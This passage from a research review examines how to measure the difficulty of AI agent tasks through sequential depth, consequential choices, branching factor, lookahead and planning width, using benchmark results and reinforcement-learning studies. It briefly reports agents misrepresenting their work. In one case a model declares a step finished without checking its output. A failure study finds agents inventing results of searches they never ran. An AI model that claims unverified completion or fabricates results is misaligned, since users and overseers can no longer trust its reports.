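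Nobody can calculate the ideal depth of a real task, so Huang and colleagues estimate it by limiting how many turns an agent can take. They tell the agent its limit and stop it when it gets there. The limits are 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns, with up to two tries at each. The estimated depth is the smallest limit under which either of two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, completes the task. They measure work by counting the lines of the reference solution, leaving out blank lines and comments.

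This method works only if the models merge their commands when told to hurry. Huang and colleagues checked this with puzzles whose depth they knew. Some had ten independent steps. In others, each of the ten steps needed the previous step's answer, but all the steps were written out in an ordinary file. An agent that writes a script can finish either kind in two or three turns. With a cap of three turns, the two models passed all 12 runs. An older model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, passed none because it kept working through the steps one or two turns at a time. In a third kind of puzzle, the answer to each step was the key that decrypted the next, and no model could pass a six-step version in three turns.

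### Most long benchmark tasks are shallow

Huang and colleagues used this method to audit 734 tasks from six datasets. Four of the datasets are synthetic, meaning a program generated the tasks, and people wrote or reviewed the tasks in the other two. The table gives medians for the tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved at least once without a cap. It also includes a new dataset that Huang and colleagues built.

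| Dataset | Solved tasks | Turns without a cap | Depth | Work (lines) | Share with depth of 3 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax (synthetic) | 94 | 5 | 1 | 58 | 100% |
| FACET (synthetic) | 53 | 7 | 2 | 204 | 92% |
| SETA (synthetic) | 91 | 5 | 1 | 25 | 98% |
| RST (synthetic) | 58 | 7 | 2 | 119 | 79% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (human) | 37 | 8 | 1 | 44 | 89% |
| TerminalWorld-Verified (human) | 68 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 90% |
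| New dataset | 54 | 45 | 40 | 315 | 0% |

Of the 296 solved synthetic tasks, 278 (94%) had a depth of three or less. In TMax and SETA, a model could pass nearly nine in ten tasks by sending every command in its first turn, without reading any output. Automatic generation has mostly made tasks bigger. Synthetic tasks have a median of 68 lines of work, compared with 17 for human tasks, but 6% of synthetic tasks have a depth of five or more, compared with 10% of human tasks.

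When a model does a task in one turn, it issues about as many commands as it would with no cap on turns, but writes about twice as much text. It seems to make up for not seeing the output by reasoning about what it would be. This doesn't always work. On one of the new tasks, GPT-6 Luna had to carry out five operations in a given order and keep a log. It sent all five commands together. The first stopped to ask for confirmation and took the commands that followed as the reply, so the log came out in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna declared that part of the task finished without reading the output, although the task needed at least one look at it.

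The new dataset has 105 tasks, most of them in six parts. An AI agent wrote each part after carrying it out in real software. Every part was meant to contain at least one point where the usual method fails in a way that only running the commands reveals. In one, the agent copies a plug-in to the directory for the installed version of a program. The copy succeeds, but the program looks for plug-ins elsewhere, which the agent discovers only when it tries to load one. To check that the depth didn't simply come from giving the tasks in parts, Huang and colleagues merged the parts of 25 tasks into single instructions. Measured depth did not fall in 17 of them.

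### Whether depth predicts failure

If sequential depth matters, then among tasks that require the same amount of work, agents should fail more often on the deeper ones. Huang and colleagues tested this on the 105 solved tasks from the two human datasets, using the published success rates of other models. They used a rank partial correlation, which replaces every value by its rank, removes the part of depth and of success that work can account for, and correlates what is left. The correlation was −0.31 across the two datasets and −0.49 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, which had only 37 tasks, so deeper tasks were harder. But squaring the correlations shows that depth accounts for only about 10% of the remaining variation in the ranks of success rates across the two datasets, and 24% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

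On the new dataset the correlation was −0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.53 to −0.02. On the two human datasets, the number of turns an agent took when uncapped had no relation to success after controlling for depth (+0.06, interval −0.18 to +0.26). This is good evidence against using realised length as a measure of difficulty. Terminal-Bench task writers also rated deeper tasks as more difficult, with a correlation of +0.55 after controlling for work.

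Depth and work seem to matter mainly in combination. Huang and colleagues divided the tasks in the human datasets into four groups, splitting them at a depth of two and at the median amount of work. Tasks large in both had an average success rate at the 29th percentile of their dataset. The other three groups lay between the 53rd and 59th percentiles, so tasks large in only one were no harder than tasks small in both. One possible reason is that an agent can easily take a second look when there is little else to keep track of. However, a depth of two is a low dividing line, since a task that deep needs just one look at the output before the agent finishes. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a small task with a depth of 40 would be hard.

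The new dataset has many tasks of that depth. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best of the six models tested, completed 47% of them, while GLM-5.3-Flash completed 16%. Their pass rates on each part were closer, at about 88% and 74%, but the gap grows over six parts, as the formula from Sinha and colleagues would predict. These tasks also involve a lot of work and deliberately chosen pitfalls, so the low success rates don't show how much of the difficulty comes from depth.

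The depth estimates rest on two models, and adding the second, GLM-5.3-Flash, lowered the estimate for 40 of the 160 existing tasks on which it ran, so a third model might lower more of them. Tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never solved have no estimate, which leaves out some of the hardest cases. The estimates may also be circular, because a model that often fails a task for some unrelated reason may fail both tries under a cap that was really sufficient, making the task look deeper than it is. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had solved in both of its runs without a cap. The correlation on the human datasets became stronger, at −0.43, so unreliable runs probably don't explain the result.

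Depth also counts every round equally, whatever is at stake. An agent that checks every minute whether a slow program has finished adds as much depth with each check as it would with a difficult diagnosis. Two tasks with a depth of 20 can therefore differ as much in their number of consequential choices as two tasks of the same duration.

Huang and colleagues controlled for lines of code but not for human time, which is the biggest gap in their study as evidence in the dispute over METR's measure. People also have to go through the rounds, and METR would count the time they spend waiting for the output, reading it and working out what to do next. Deep tasks are therefore likely to have long durations, and depth may predict failure only because duration does. Testing this would require measuring the depth of tasks that people have already been timed on, then checking whether the deeper ones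 are harder for AI agents at the same duration.

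## Choices that decide the outcome

Sequential depth counts a decisive choice the same as a trivial one. To tell them apart, we need to measure how much the chance of success varies between the options at each point.

Suppose an agent is in a situation *s* with *n* options. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the chance that it eventually succeeds if it takes option *a* now and then carries on as it usually does. The gap at *s* is the chance of success after the best option minus the chance after a typical one, meaning the average over all the options:

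$$G(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

A choice is consequential if its gap is large. In the table, the wedding guest has decided to go by train and makes each of five choices at random. Each row assumes that the guest took the better option in the rows above.

| Choice | Chance after the better option | Chance after the other option | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi or walk to the station | 46% | 44% | 45% | 1 point |
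| Ticket machine or counter | 47% | 45% | 46% | 1 point |
| Left or right platform | 94% | 0% | 47% | 47 points |
| Front or rear carriage | 94% | 94% | 94% | 0 points |
| Taxi or bus to the wedding | 96% | 92% | 94% | 2 points |

The guest starts with a 45% chance of reaching the wedding, and each good choice raises it by the size of the gap, up to 96%. The choice of platform accounts for 47 points of that 51-point increase. A guest who gets the other four choices right but guesses the platform has a 48% chance.

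Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, call *Q* an action value. It is the total reward the program can expect if it takes a certain action now and then continues as usual. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the action value is simply the chance of success. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, wanted a trained program to coach a beginner with a limited number of hints. Their program saved its hints for situations with high state importance, the best action value minus the worst:

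$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

They credit the formula to earlier work by Clouse. In Pac-Man, an arcade game where ghosts chase the player through a maze, many moves were trivial, and importance peaked periodically.

With two options, state importance is twice the gap, but with more options the ratio can vary. A driver on an empty motorway could steer into the barrier at any moment, so state importance is high for the whole drive. But if one steering option in ten is fatal and the rest are safe, the gap is only 10 points. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) also compares the best action with the average one. In its example, a self-driving car with no traffic nearby can speed up or slow down a little without consequence, but must slow down at once if the car in front brakes hard.

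Adding absurd options to the list also lowers the average and makes the gap look bigger. For a real agent, we can weight each option by how often the agent takes it. The gap then measures how much the agent loses, on average, by not always choosing the best option.

Measuring the gap as a chance of success also gives it fixed units. Action values have no natural scale, so the difference between two of them can be arbitrarily large, as *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) points out. The threshold for a "large" gap is still a convention. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) measures importance by how much choosing an action reduces the variance of the reward, and treats the top tenth of situations as critical. A claim that a task contains six consequential choices therefore means little unless the threshold is stated.

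### Where the definition gets difficult

The gap depends on how well the agent plays afterwards. Against their usual opponents, a chess sacrifice might win 90% of the time for a grandmaster and 20% for a beginner, while a quiet move wins 60% of the time for either. The grandmaster should sacrifice and the beginner shouldn't. Torrey and Taylor used the trained program's action values, so they measured how much a choice matters to an expert. To predict whether an AI system will succeed, we need that system's own action values. Unlike duration, the number of consequential choices therefore depends on the agent as well as the task.

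Some choices matter only in combination. Suppose the engineer moving the customer records has two backups of the old database, and there is a 40% chance that the new copy is faulty. Deleting one backup does no harm, but deleting both creates a 40% chance of losing the records. On Monday the engineer deletes one, when there is only a 10% chance that they will delete the other. This lowers the chance of success from 100% to 96%, and the formula gives a gap of 2 points. Deleting the second backup on Friday lowers the chance from 100% to 60%, and the formula gives a gap of 20 points. The formula assigns most of the loss to whichever deletion comes second, although the loss requires both. When choices interact like this, comparing whole combinations of options makes more sense.

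An agent can also fail to notice that it has a choice. In 2018 Huang and colleagues called this kind of oversight a false negative, as when a driving program doesn't recognise that stopping at a red light is critical. While the agent in the "Alex Turner" run waited for a reply, it could at any turn have checked who had received its message. If we counted only the options it considered, those turns would contain no choices. The formula should therefore cover every option open to the agent. But somebody else then has to list those options, which is easy in Pac-Man and much harder in an office.

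### Where errors enter a run

In the "Alex Turner" run, only two of the 98 actions had any outside effect. To find out where mistakes occur more generally, Wang and colleagues had Claude record the earliest mistake that contributed to the failure in each of their 95 failed runs. In the 88 runs that came from a public collection called Who&When, this mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run.

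The most common mistake, in 42% of the 95 runs, was that the agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. In another 26%, the agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never performed. In 11%, it misread or ignored an observation. Most of these failures began with a poor decision or a fabrication, and only a few with a broken tool or a badly written task.

People had marked the decisive mistake in each of the 88 Who&When runs. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Where Claude chose an earlier step, the plan or the list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the step people had marked acted on it.

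In 72% of the 95 runs, something contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. These figures depend on Claude's reading, which Wang and colleagues have not yet compared with a human annotator's. The earliest mistake also needn't be the most consequential, since the agent might already have had little chance of success.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the chance of success directly. They took failed runs by a coding agent, rebuilt the state of the computer after selected steps, and let the agent continue from each one many times. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success from that step. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its successes fell from 9 in 32 continuations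 to none in 32. Such a drop shows how much worse the action was than the agent's usual behaviour, but not how much better the best option would have been, so it is related to the gap but not identical to it.

Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the loss, and erosion otherwise. Of 47 failed runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. A weaker agent had 20 cliffs and 40 erosions. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, usually while the agent was reading something. Only 6% of these drops happened when the agent edited code. The agent seems to have failed when it adopted a wrong idea, before it had changed anything.

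This is mixed evidence for the claim that a few choices decide a task. About a third of the failures fit the claim. In the rest, the agent's chances of success fell over several steps, which is closer to the steady risk that Ord proposed. The split is also uncertain, because in simulations by Shen and colleagues, their procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time.

The 47 runs came from 21 of the 150 tasks, those on which the agent succeeded in two to six of its eight attempts. On 105 tasks, all eight attempts had the same outcome, so the choices that varied between attempts probably made little difference for this agent. A better agent's choices might still affect the outcome on the 28 tasks that this one always failed.

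### Choosing between two directions

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems make such consequential choices well. Its benchmark contains 502 forks, points in an agent's run where it could go in two directions and one led to a better outcome. The paper calls the ability to pick the better direction "taste". A model sees the task, the agent's run up to the fork and a neutral description of each direction, but nothing that happened afterwards.

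The forks come from recorded runs on software engineering and machine learning research tasks. Some are points where two attempts at the same task diverged, one ending well and the other badly. In one example, the task was to repair a language model with a damaged table of word representations. One attempt retrained the table and reduced the model's error score to 7.4, while the other kept rescaling the numbers in it and got no lower than 10.1. The rest are detours, where an agent took one direction, hit an observed failure and then completed the task another way.

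A language model proposed 4,657 candidate forks and rejected most of them itself. Pan and colleagues then used four other models as judges, discarding a fork if all four could guess the answer from the wording alone and keeping it only if all four agreed with the label after reading the full record. This left 10.8% of the candidates. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 forks, including some the judges had removed. After seeing the outcomes, they agreed with the label in 98.8% of the cases where they thought one direction was clearly better.

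Pan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label how much of the future an observer would need to see before the right answer was clearly justified. They gave it the run as far as the fork, both options and the right answer. The table shows the average accuracy of 14 models at each level.

| What justifies the right option | Forks | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already visible at the fork | 158 | 62.3% |
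| Several hints visible at the fork, taken together | 219 | 42.9% |
| The result of the next step | 56 | 31.5% |
| A completed check or more extensive work | 69 | 21.0% |

The test presented every fork twice, with the options in opposite orders, and counted it as correct only if the model chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, averaged over the two fields. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest changed accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 points for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, both within the margin of error.

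Accuracy falls by 41 points from the first level to the last, and the mix of questions explains little of the decline. Detours in software engineering were the hardest type of fork, and they make up slightly more of the last level than of the first. Based on the average accuracy for each type, the change in mix would account for only about 4 points. A more serious concern is that GPT-5.5 assigned the levels. If it recognises a decisive fact only where such models generally would, the levels partly measure how easy the forks are for models. The overall scores also don't show how often models choose well in ordinary work, because the filters removed many easy forks.

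Pan and colleagues also tested whether these choices affect the outcome. An agent working on 41 software tasks succeeded 14.6% of the time without help and 39.0% of the time with notes recommending the right direction at each fork. This is more direct evidence than a correlation, because only the notes changed. However, the notes came from earlier runs of the same tasks and described the situation at each fork, so they may have helped by giving the agent facts about the task as well as by improving its choices.

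Models that do equally well on individual steps can still differ widely in how often they complete a whole task. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) tested models on isolated steps from recorded runs, then in closed loops, where each action changes the situation the model faces next. Nine models chose correctly on 67.4% to 71.3% of the isolated steps, but their success rates in closed loops ranged from 5.7% to 32.9%. Three of them tied at 67.8% on isolated steps but had closed-loop success rates of 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7%.

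The three models tied partly because unanswered questions counted as errors. The two more successful models left 13% to 14% of the single-step questions unanswered, while the third answered them all. Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B make a cleaner comparison because both answered every question. They scored 68.9% and 67.8% on single steps, but 26.2% and 5.7% in closed loops.

Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate as a task goes on. Another possibility is that the weaker model makes more of its errors at consequential choices. Accuracy per step would not show this, because it gives trivial and decisive steps the same weight. Their data can't separate these explanations, partly because the isolated steps and the closed loops come from different tasks.

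### Recognising a consequential choice in time

Consequential choices are hard to identify even in hindsight, and an agent has to recognise them before it knows the outcome. Shen and colleagues asked four AI judges to read the 47 failed runs and mark the first mistake in each. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The two newest judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. *FALAT* (2026), a method that traces how the steps of a run depend on one another, found the exact step marked as decisive in 46.0% of automatically generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones.

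Experiments identify critical steps more reliably than reading through a run does. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) counts a step as critical only if replacing the agent's action with a different one turns a failed run into a success. Testing this requires an environment that researchers can return to an earlier state. Shen and colleagues exactly reconstructed only 74% of the coding runs they tried, and needed an average of 331 continuations for each run they measured.

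The researchers used their measurements to restart the agent from the beginning at points where a fresh attempt looked better than continuing. Of these restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had carried on. They calculated that restarting at the steps the judges had marked would have made the agent slightly less successful than never restarting.

A less demanding approach is to predict the outcome during the run. *Divergent Paths* (2026) estimates an unfinished run's chance of success from its history and a few earlier runs of the same task whose outcomes are known. A sharp fall in that estimate would be a warning, but it would come after the agent had made the choice. To act in time, the agent would need an estimate for each option before choosing.

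The results on taste suggest that this is sometimes possible. At 377 of the 502 forks, GPT-5.5 judged that the evidence available at the time was enough to justify the right option, although it had access to the answer. The benchmark also identifies each fork and describes both directions, which a working agent would have to notice for itself. Models reasoned longest at the forks that required looking furthest ahead, so they may be partly able to recognise which choices are difficult.

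Most of these methods depend on repeating a task or having records of earlier attempts. A tenant negotiating a lease usually has one attempt, and the landlord remembers what the tenant said.

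## Branching factor and lookahead

The branching factor of a plan, *b*, is the average number of options at each choice. If a plan contains *d* choices with *b* options each, its tree has *b*^*d* lines, or distinct paths from the root to an ending. A chess player has about 35 legal moves at a typical turn, and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting both players', so chess has roughly 35^80, or 10^123, lines. Go has about 250 options per turn over 150 moves, which gives 10^360 lines. Checkers has only 2.8 options per turn, mostly because a player who can capture must do so, and its 70 moves give 10^31 lines.

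The size of a game tree measures how much work it would take to examine every line of play. No chess player or program does this, so tree size may be only weakly related to how often a player makes mistakes.

### Equal trees with unequal demands

Suppose one plan has 20 choices with 2 options each, and another has 4 choices with 32 options each. Both have 1,048,576 possible paths. If only one path succeeds and an agent picks the wrong option 3% of the time at each choice, it completes the first plan 54% of the time and the second 89% of the time. By this calculation, having many choices lowers the success rate more than having many options per choice.

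The calculation assumes that choosing among 32 options is no more error-prone than choosing between two, which is doubtful. The table shows the second plan under this assumption and two others. In all three, the agent gets 3% of two-option choices wrong, so the first plan's chance of success stays at 54%.

| How errors depend on the number of options | Accuracy at a choice among 32 | Success over 4 choices |
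|---|---|---|
| No effect | 97% | 89% |
| A choice among 32 is like five two-way choices in a row | 86% | 54% |
| Each wrong option has a separate 3% chance of looking best | 39% | 2% |

In the middle row, the two plans are equally hard. Accuracy at a choice among *b* options is then *b*^(−*c*) for some constant *c*, and the chance of completing the plan is

$$P = \left(b^{-c}\right)^d = \left(b^d\right)^{-c}$$

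which depends only on the size of the tree. If errors grow more slowly than this as options are added, long plans are harder than broad ones of the same tree size. If errors grow faster, broad plans are harder.

Some evidence goes against the top row, at least for people. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* tracked where people looked on a map before they set off, and found that branching factor was among the features most directly correlated with the map's difficulty. The number of forks was another, so the effect of extra options alone is unclear.

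A choice between only two options can also be hard, as it was at the forks Pan and colleagues collected. The number of options can matter less than how hard it is to tell good ones from bad.

### How skill shrinks the tree

A planner rarely examines every option. If it examines *N* lines to a depth of *d*, its effective branching factor is *N*^(1/*d*), the branching factor of a full tree of the same depth with that many lines. Unlike the raw branching factor, which is a property of the task, the effective branching factor depends on the planner.

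Chess programs reduce their effective branching factor with alpha–beta pruning. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then considers a second move and finds a reply that would win the program's queen. That reply already makes the second move worse than the first, so the program can drop it without examining the opponent's other replies. If the program examines the best moves first, it needs to search only about *b*^(*d*/2) lines. In chess this cuts the effective branching factor from 35 to about 6, so the program can look roughly twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. It still picks the move that a full search to the same depth would pick.

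People prune more heavily and less safely. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, but most strong players consider about four, and six never appear in a database of 2.7 million master games. Over ten choices, considering four options instead of 20 reduces the tree from about 10 trillion lines to about 1 million. But people may also prune the best move. A player whose queen is under attack may consider only moves that rescue it, and overlook a check that would force the opponent to move their king first.

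One model of problem-solving, drawn from chess, gives each branch a quality and a difficulty. A solver notices most of the good branches, misses most of those that are too difficult for it, and searches the smaller tree that remains. It can fail by never noticing the right branch or by randomly slipping off the right path. According to the model, skill largely overcomes a high branching factor, because a skilled solver ignores the bad branches, but slips still accumulate over a deep tree. For example, extending a video game from a couple of levels to many requires little new insight but creates many more chances to slip.

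The distinction matters for forecasts of time horizons. If AI systems fail mainly because they miss difficult branches, a future system might notice everything people notice and have a reasonable chance at tasks of any length. If they fail mainly through slips they can't repair, their chance of success will approach zero as tasks get longer, provided the risk per step doesn't shrink towards zero.

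METR's repeated runs of the same task partly test whether slips cause most failures. An agent's runs usually all succeed or all fail, whereas slips should produce mixed results on tasks of middling length. Repeated failure on a very long task is only weak evidence against slips, since an agent with a 1% chance of a fatal slip per step would almost never get through 500 steps. But GPT-5 was also consistent on most tasks close to its time horizon, always succeeding on some and always failing on others. Slips at a constant rate per hour wouldn't produce that split, so it must come from something about the tasks themselves, possibly difficult branches.

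The model's assumption that skill can't reduce slips is less convincing. Sinha and colleagues' adding task had no branches, yet larger models and models that reasoned before answering made fewer slips on it. Skill therefore helps with depth as well as breadth, although errors still accumulate at any rate above zero.

### Looking ahead and waiting for results

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* measured lookahead depth, the number of steps a planner must search ahead, with puzzles that people solved on their phones. The player traced a path through a grid, collecting every gem without visiting any point twice. In some puzzles, always going to the nearest gem was enough, which is a depth of 1. In others this led to a dead end, and the player had to plan two to eight gems ahead.

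The player can see the whole grid from the start and could work out the entire path before moving, so the sequential depth is one, even if the lookahead depth is eight. The server repair, by contrast, takes five rounds, but if each error message makes the next fix obvious, the engineer never has to think more than one step ahead.

The lookahead a planner needs also depends on how well it can judge a position. A grandmaster who sees at a glance that an endgame is lost doesn't have to play it out, but a beginner does. To compare tasks, we need to hold this ability constant.

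### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, did so by assuming a planner with no judgement whatever. It evaluates positions by playing on at random. At each step, the planner tries every possible sequence of *k* actions. After each sequence it finishes the game with random moves, does this *m* times, and averages the rewards. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and starts again from the next step. In a game of *T* steps with *A* possible actions at each, this requires *T*²*A*^*k* *m* steps of practice. Writing *m* as a power of *A* turns this into *T*²*A*^*H*, where *H* is the effective horizon:

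$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

Here *m*ₖ is the smallest number of random finishes the planner needs to find the best possible strategy at least half the time. Suppose there are four actions, and the planner does best by looking one step ahead and using 64 random finishes. Since 64 is 4³, the random finishes take as much computation as three more steps of exhaustive lookahead, so the effective horizon is 1 + 3 = 4.

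The effective horizon is short when a good choice now raises the average reward even if the rest of the game is played at random. This can happen even when the reward comes at the very end. If only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is about as long as the game. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game with three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. A game of that size would take more than 10^25 steps of practice in the worst case, but two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, each solved the Freeway task in fewer than 1.5 million steps.

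To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen games and 33 grid worlds. These had between 3 and 18 actions and lasted 10 to 200 steps. The researchers used a program to list every state of each environment so that they could compute the effective horizon and the competing measures. They then trained PPO and DQN on each environment for five million steps. PPO found the best strategy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

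In 104 of the 155, choosing the action that did best under random play was the best strategy. PPO solved 80 of those 104, but only 15 of the other 51.

The table compares five measures. The correlations show how well each measure ranked the solved environments by how much practice they required. The accuracies show how often each measure correctly predicted whether the algorithm would solve an environment, using the best cut-off for these data.

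| Measure | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the whole tree | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |
| States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 0.31 | 67% | 77% |
| Random play needed to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 72% | 85% |
| Lookahead needed if later rewards are ignored | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |

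Tree size was only slightly more accurate than always predicting success, which would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN. The effective horizon ranked the environments best for both algorithms, about as well as one algorithm's results ranked them for the other. It also predicted success most accurately, by a wide margin for PPO but by only one percentage point for DQN.

These environments are deterministic, so an action always has the same effect in the same state. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added randomness by having the game repeat the previous action with 25% probability at each step. They wrote a learning algorithm that explores at random and looks only a few steps ahead. It found the best strategy in 85% of the environments where both PPO and DQN did, but in none where both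 failed. Most of these games therefore seem to need little lookahead even when their outcomes are uncertain.

The effective horizon has two drawbacks as a measure of plans. Calculating it requires a complete table of states, which nobody has for a business negotiation. It also measures how much practice an algorithm needs to learn a game. These algorithms could practise for millions of steps, but someone who gets one attempt at a plan can't find the best first move by completing the plan with random moves 64 times.

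### Planning width

Another reason some huge trees can be easy to search is that the planner has to keep track of only a few facts together. Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner introduced a measure of this number, called width, in 2012. A planning program describes each state as a list of facts that are true or false, such as "the red block is on the table". Their search works outwards from the starting state and discards any new state in which no fact is true for the first time. If that fails, it starts again and keeps any state in which some pair of facts is true together for the first time, then moves on to sets of three, and so on.

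The width of a problem is the smallest number *k* for which a chain of stepping stones, each consisting of at most *k* facts, leads from the start to the goal. In such a chain, every shortest plan for reaching one stepping stone can be turned into a shortest plan for the next by adding one action.

Bonet and Geffner illustrate this with toy blocks in *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (2020). To uncover a block at the bottom of a pile, the planner moves the blocks above it to the table one at a time, starting from the top. Each intermediate goal is a single fact, so the width is 1. To put block X on block Y when both are buried in different piles, the planner has to uncover Y while keeping X uncovered. It has to track two facts at once, so the width is 2.

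With *N* facts, the search examines at most *N*^*k* states before it solves a problem of width *k*. For 100 facts and a width of 2, that is at most 10,000 states however long the plan is, whereas a plan with 20 choices and 10 options at each has 10^20 possible sequences. Having more options at each choice increases the search's work only in proportion to their number.

Small widths are common. Lipovetzky and Geffner split the problems used in planning competitions up to 2012 into 37,921 problems with one goal each. A search for new pairs of facts solved more than 88% of them, including every problem in 26 of the 37 domains. The splitting helped a good deal. *Planning for Novelty* (2021), a survey of these methods, notes that the basic search isn't practical when a problem has several goals that must all hold at the end.

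A problem's width also depends on how we describe the problem. If each package has its own name, the width of moving packages one by one between two rooms grows with the number of packages. If we treat the packages as interchangeable and only count them, the width is 2. Part of the skill of planning may be finding a description that makes the problem narrow, and width doesn't measure this skill.

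### How far ahead people look

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) estimates how far ahead people look in four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board by fitting a computer model to each player's moves. The model searches a tree, prunes weak branches and sometimes overlooks features of the board. A player's planning depth is the length of the best line of play for both sides in the model's tree.

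Thirty people played over five sessions, and their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. The players' judgement of positions got slightly worse, which lowered their strength by about 7 points. The largest gain came from fewer lapses of attention, which is further evidence against a model in which skill does not reduce random slips.

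The estimated depths were four to six moves, more than players reported or earlier studies had found. The estimates fell when the model could stop searching once its decision was unlikely to change. Estimated depth increased with practice under different stopping rules, so that increase is more reliable than the depth estimates themselves.

In a separate experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they planned more deeply but played no better, possibly because they also overlooked more.

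Psychologists have long argued about whether experts rely more on search or on recognising patterns. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023), a commentary on the study, takes up this debate. Search and pattern recognition may be hard to separate. Stronger players were also better at reconstructing the board features that matter, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that this lets them evaluate positions faster and so search deeper in the same time.

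How far people look ahead depends heavily on their experience with the task, and they look much less far ahead in games they don't know. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described 121 board games to people, nearly all of them unfamiliar, and asked them to predict the results before playing. A model that looked one move ahead and imagined about six games explained 81% of the variation in their predictions. A version that looked about five moves ahead and judged positions more expertly explained 65%. The shallow model's predictions were also reasonably close to the results of perfect play, and it ran about 700 times faster.

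### When nobody has listed the options

The rules of chess define a move, but in an open-ended plan somebody has to decide what counts as one. The tenant negotiating a lease might have three options (accept, refuse or make a counter-offer) or several hundred, if every possible rent is a separate option. We could also describe a choice among 32 rents as five questions about whether to go higher or lower. This reduces the branching factor from 32 to 2 and increases the number of choices from one to five, without changing the tenant's situation. The two plans with 1,048,576 lines could be the same plan described in two ways, in which case their success rates would have to be equal.

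This kind of regrouping leaves the size of the tree unchanged, but the tree grows when someone proposes a new option. If the tenant offers to repaint the office in return for a lower rent, the tree gains a branch that nobody had listed. The landlord can add branches too, so neither *b* nor *b*^*d* has an agreed value in such a negotiation.

One substitute is to have a language model propose options and count those that are sufficiently different. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (Hamm and Ajanovic, 2026) describes a search of this kind. A language model suggests next steps, predicts the state each would lead to, and gives a yes-or-no judgment on whether that state is new compared with those already seen. The search drops states judged not to be new. Hamm and Ajanovic first wanted to measure novelty on a numerical scale, as in planning width, but language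 models did this badly, and such a scale was often hard to define.

They also calculated how much of the search could be pruned in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The average width was 1.74, and a width-based search could discard 88.2% of states, so this common test of language models has a much narrower structure than its tree suggests. The calculation relied on the game's exact rules, whereas in a negotiation the count would depend on which model proposes the options and how it distinguishes between them.

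We can also estimate the number of options an agent effectively chooses among from its behaviour over many runs. If it picks option *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the effective number of options is

$$b_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

An agent that splits its choices evenly among four options has an effective number of 4. If it instead picks one option 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the effective number is about 2.6. This measure requires no list of options in advance, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that always makes the same mistake from one that always finds the best move, because both have an effective number of 1.

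To predict success, it may be more useful to measure how often an agent thinks of a good option than to count the options. Researchers could do this with the forks from Pan and colleagues by hiding the two directions, asking the agent to propose its own, and checking whether the better of the two is among its proposals. This would only cover good options that somebody has already found.

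## Irreversible steps and dead ends

A poor choice does little harm if the agent can go back and choose again. There are two ways to define a step that prevents this. A step is irreversible in terms of reachability if no series of actions leads back to the state before it. It is irreversible in terms of resources if even the most efficient way to reach an equally good state takes enough time or other resources to matter to the goal.

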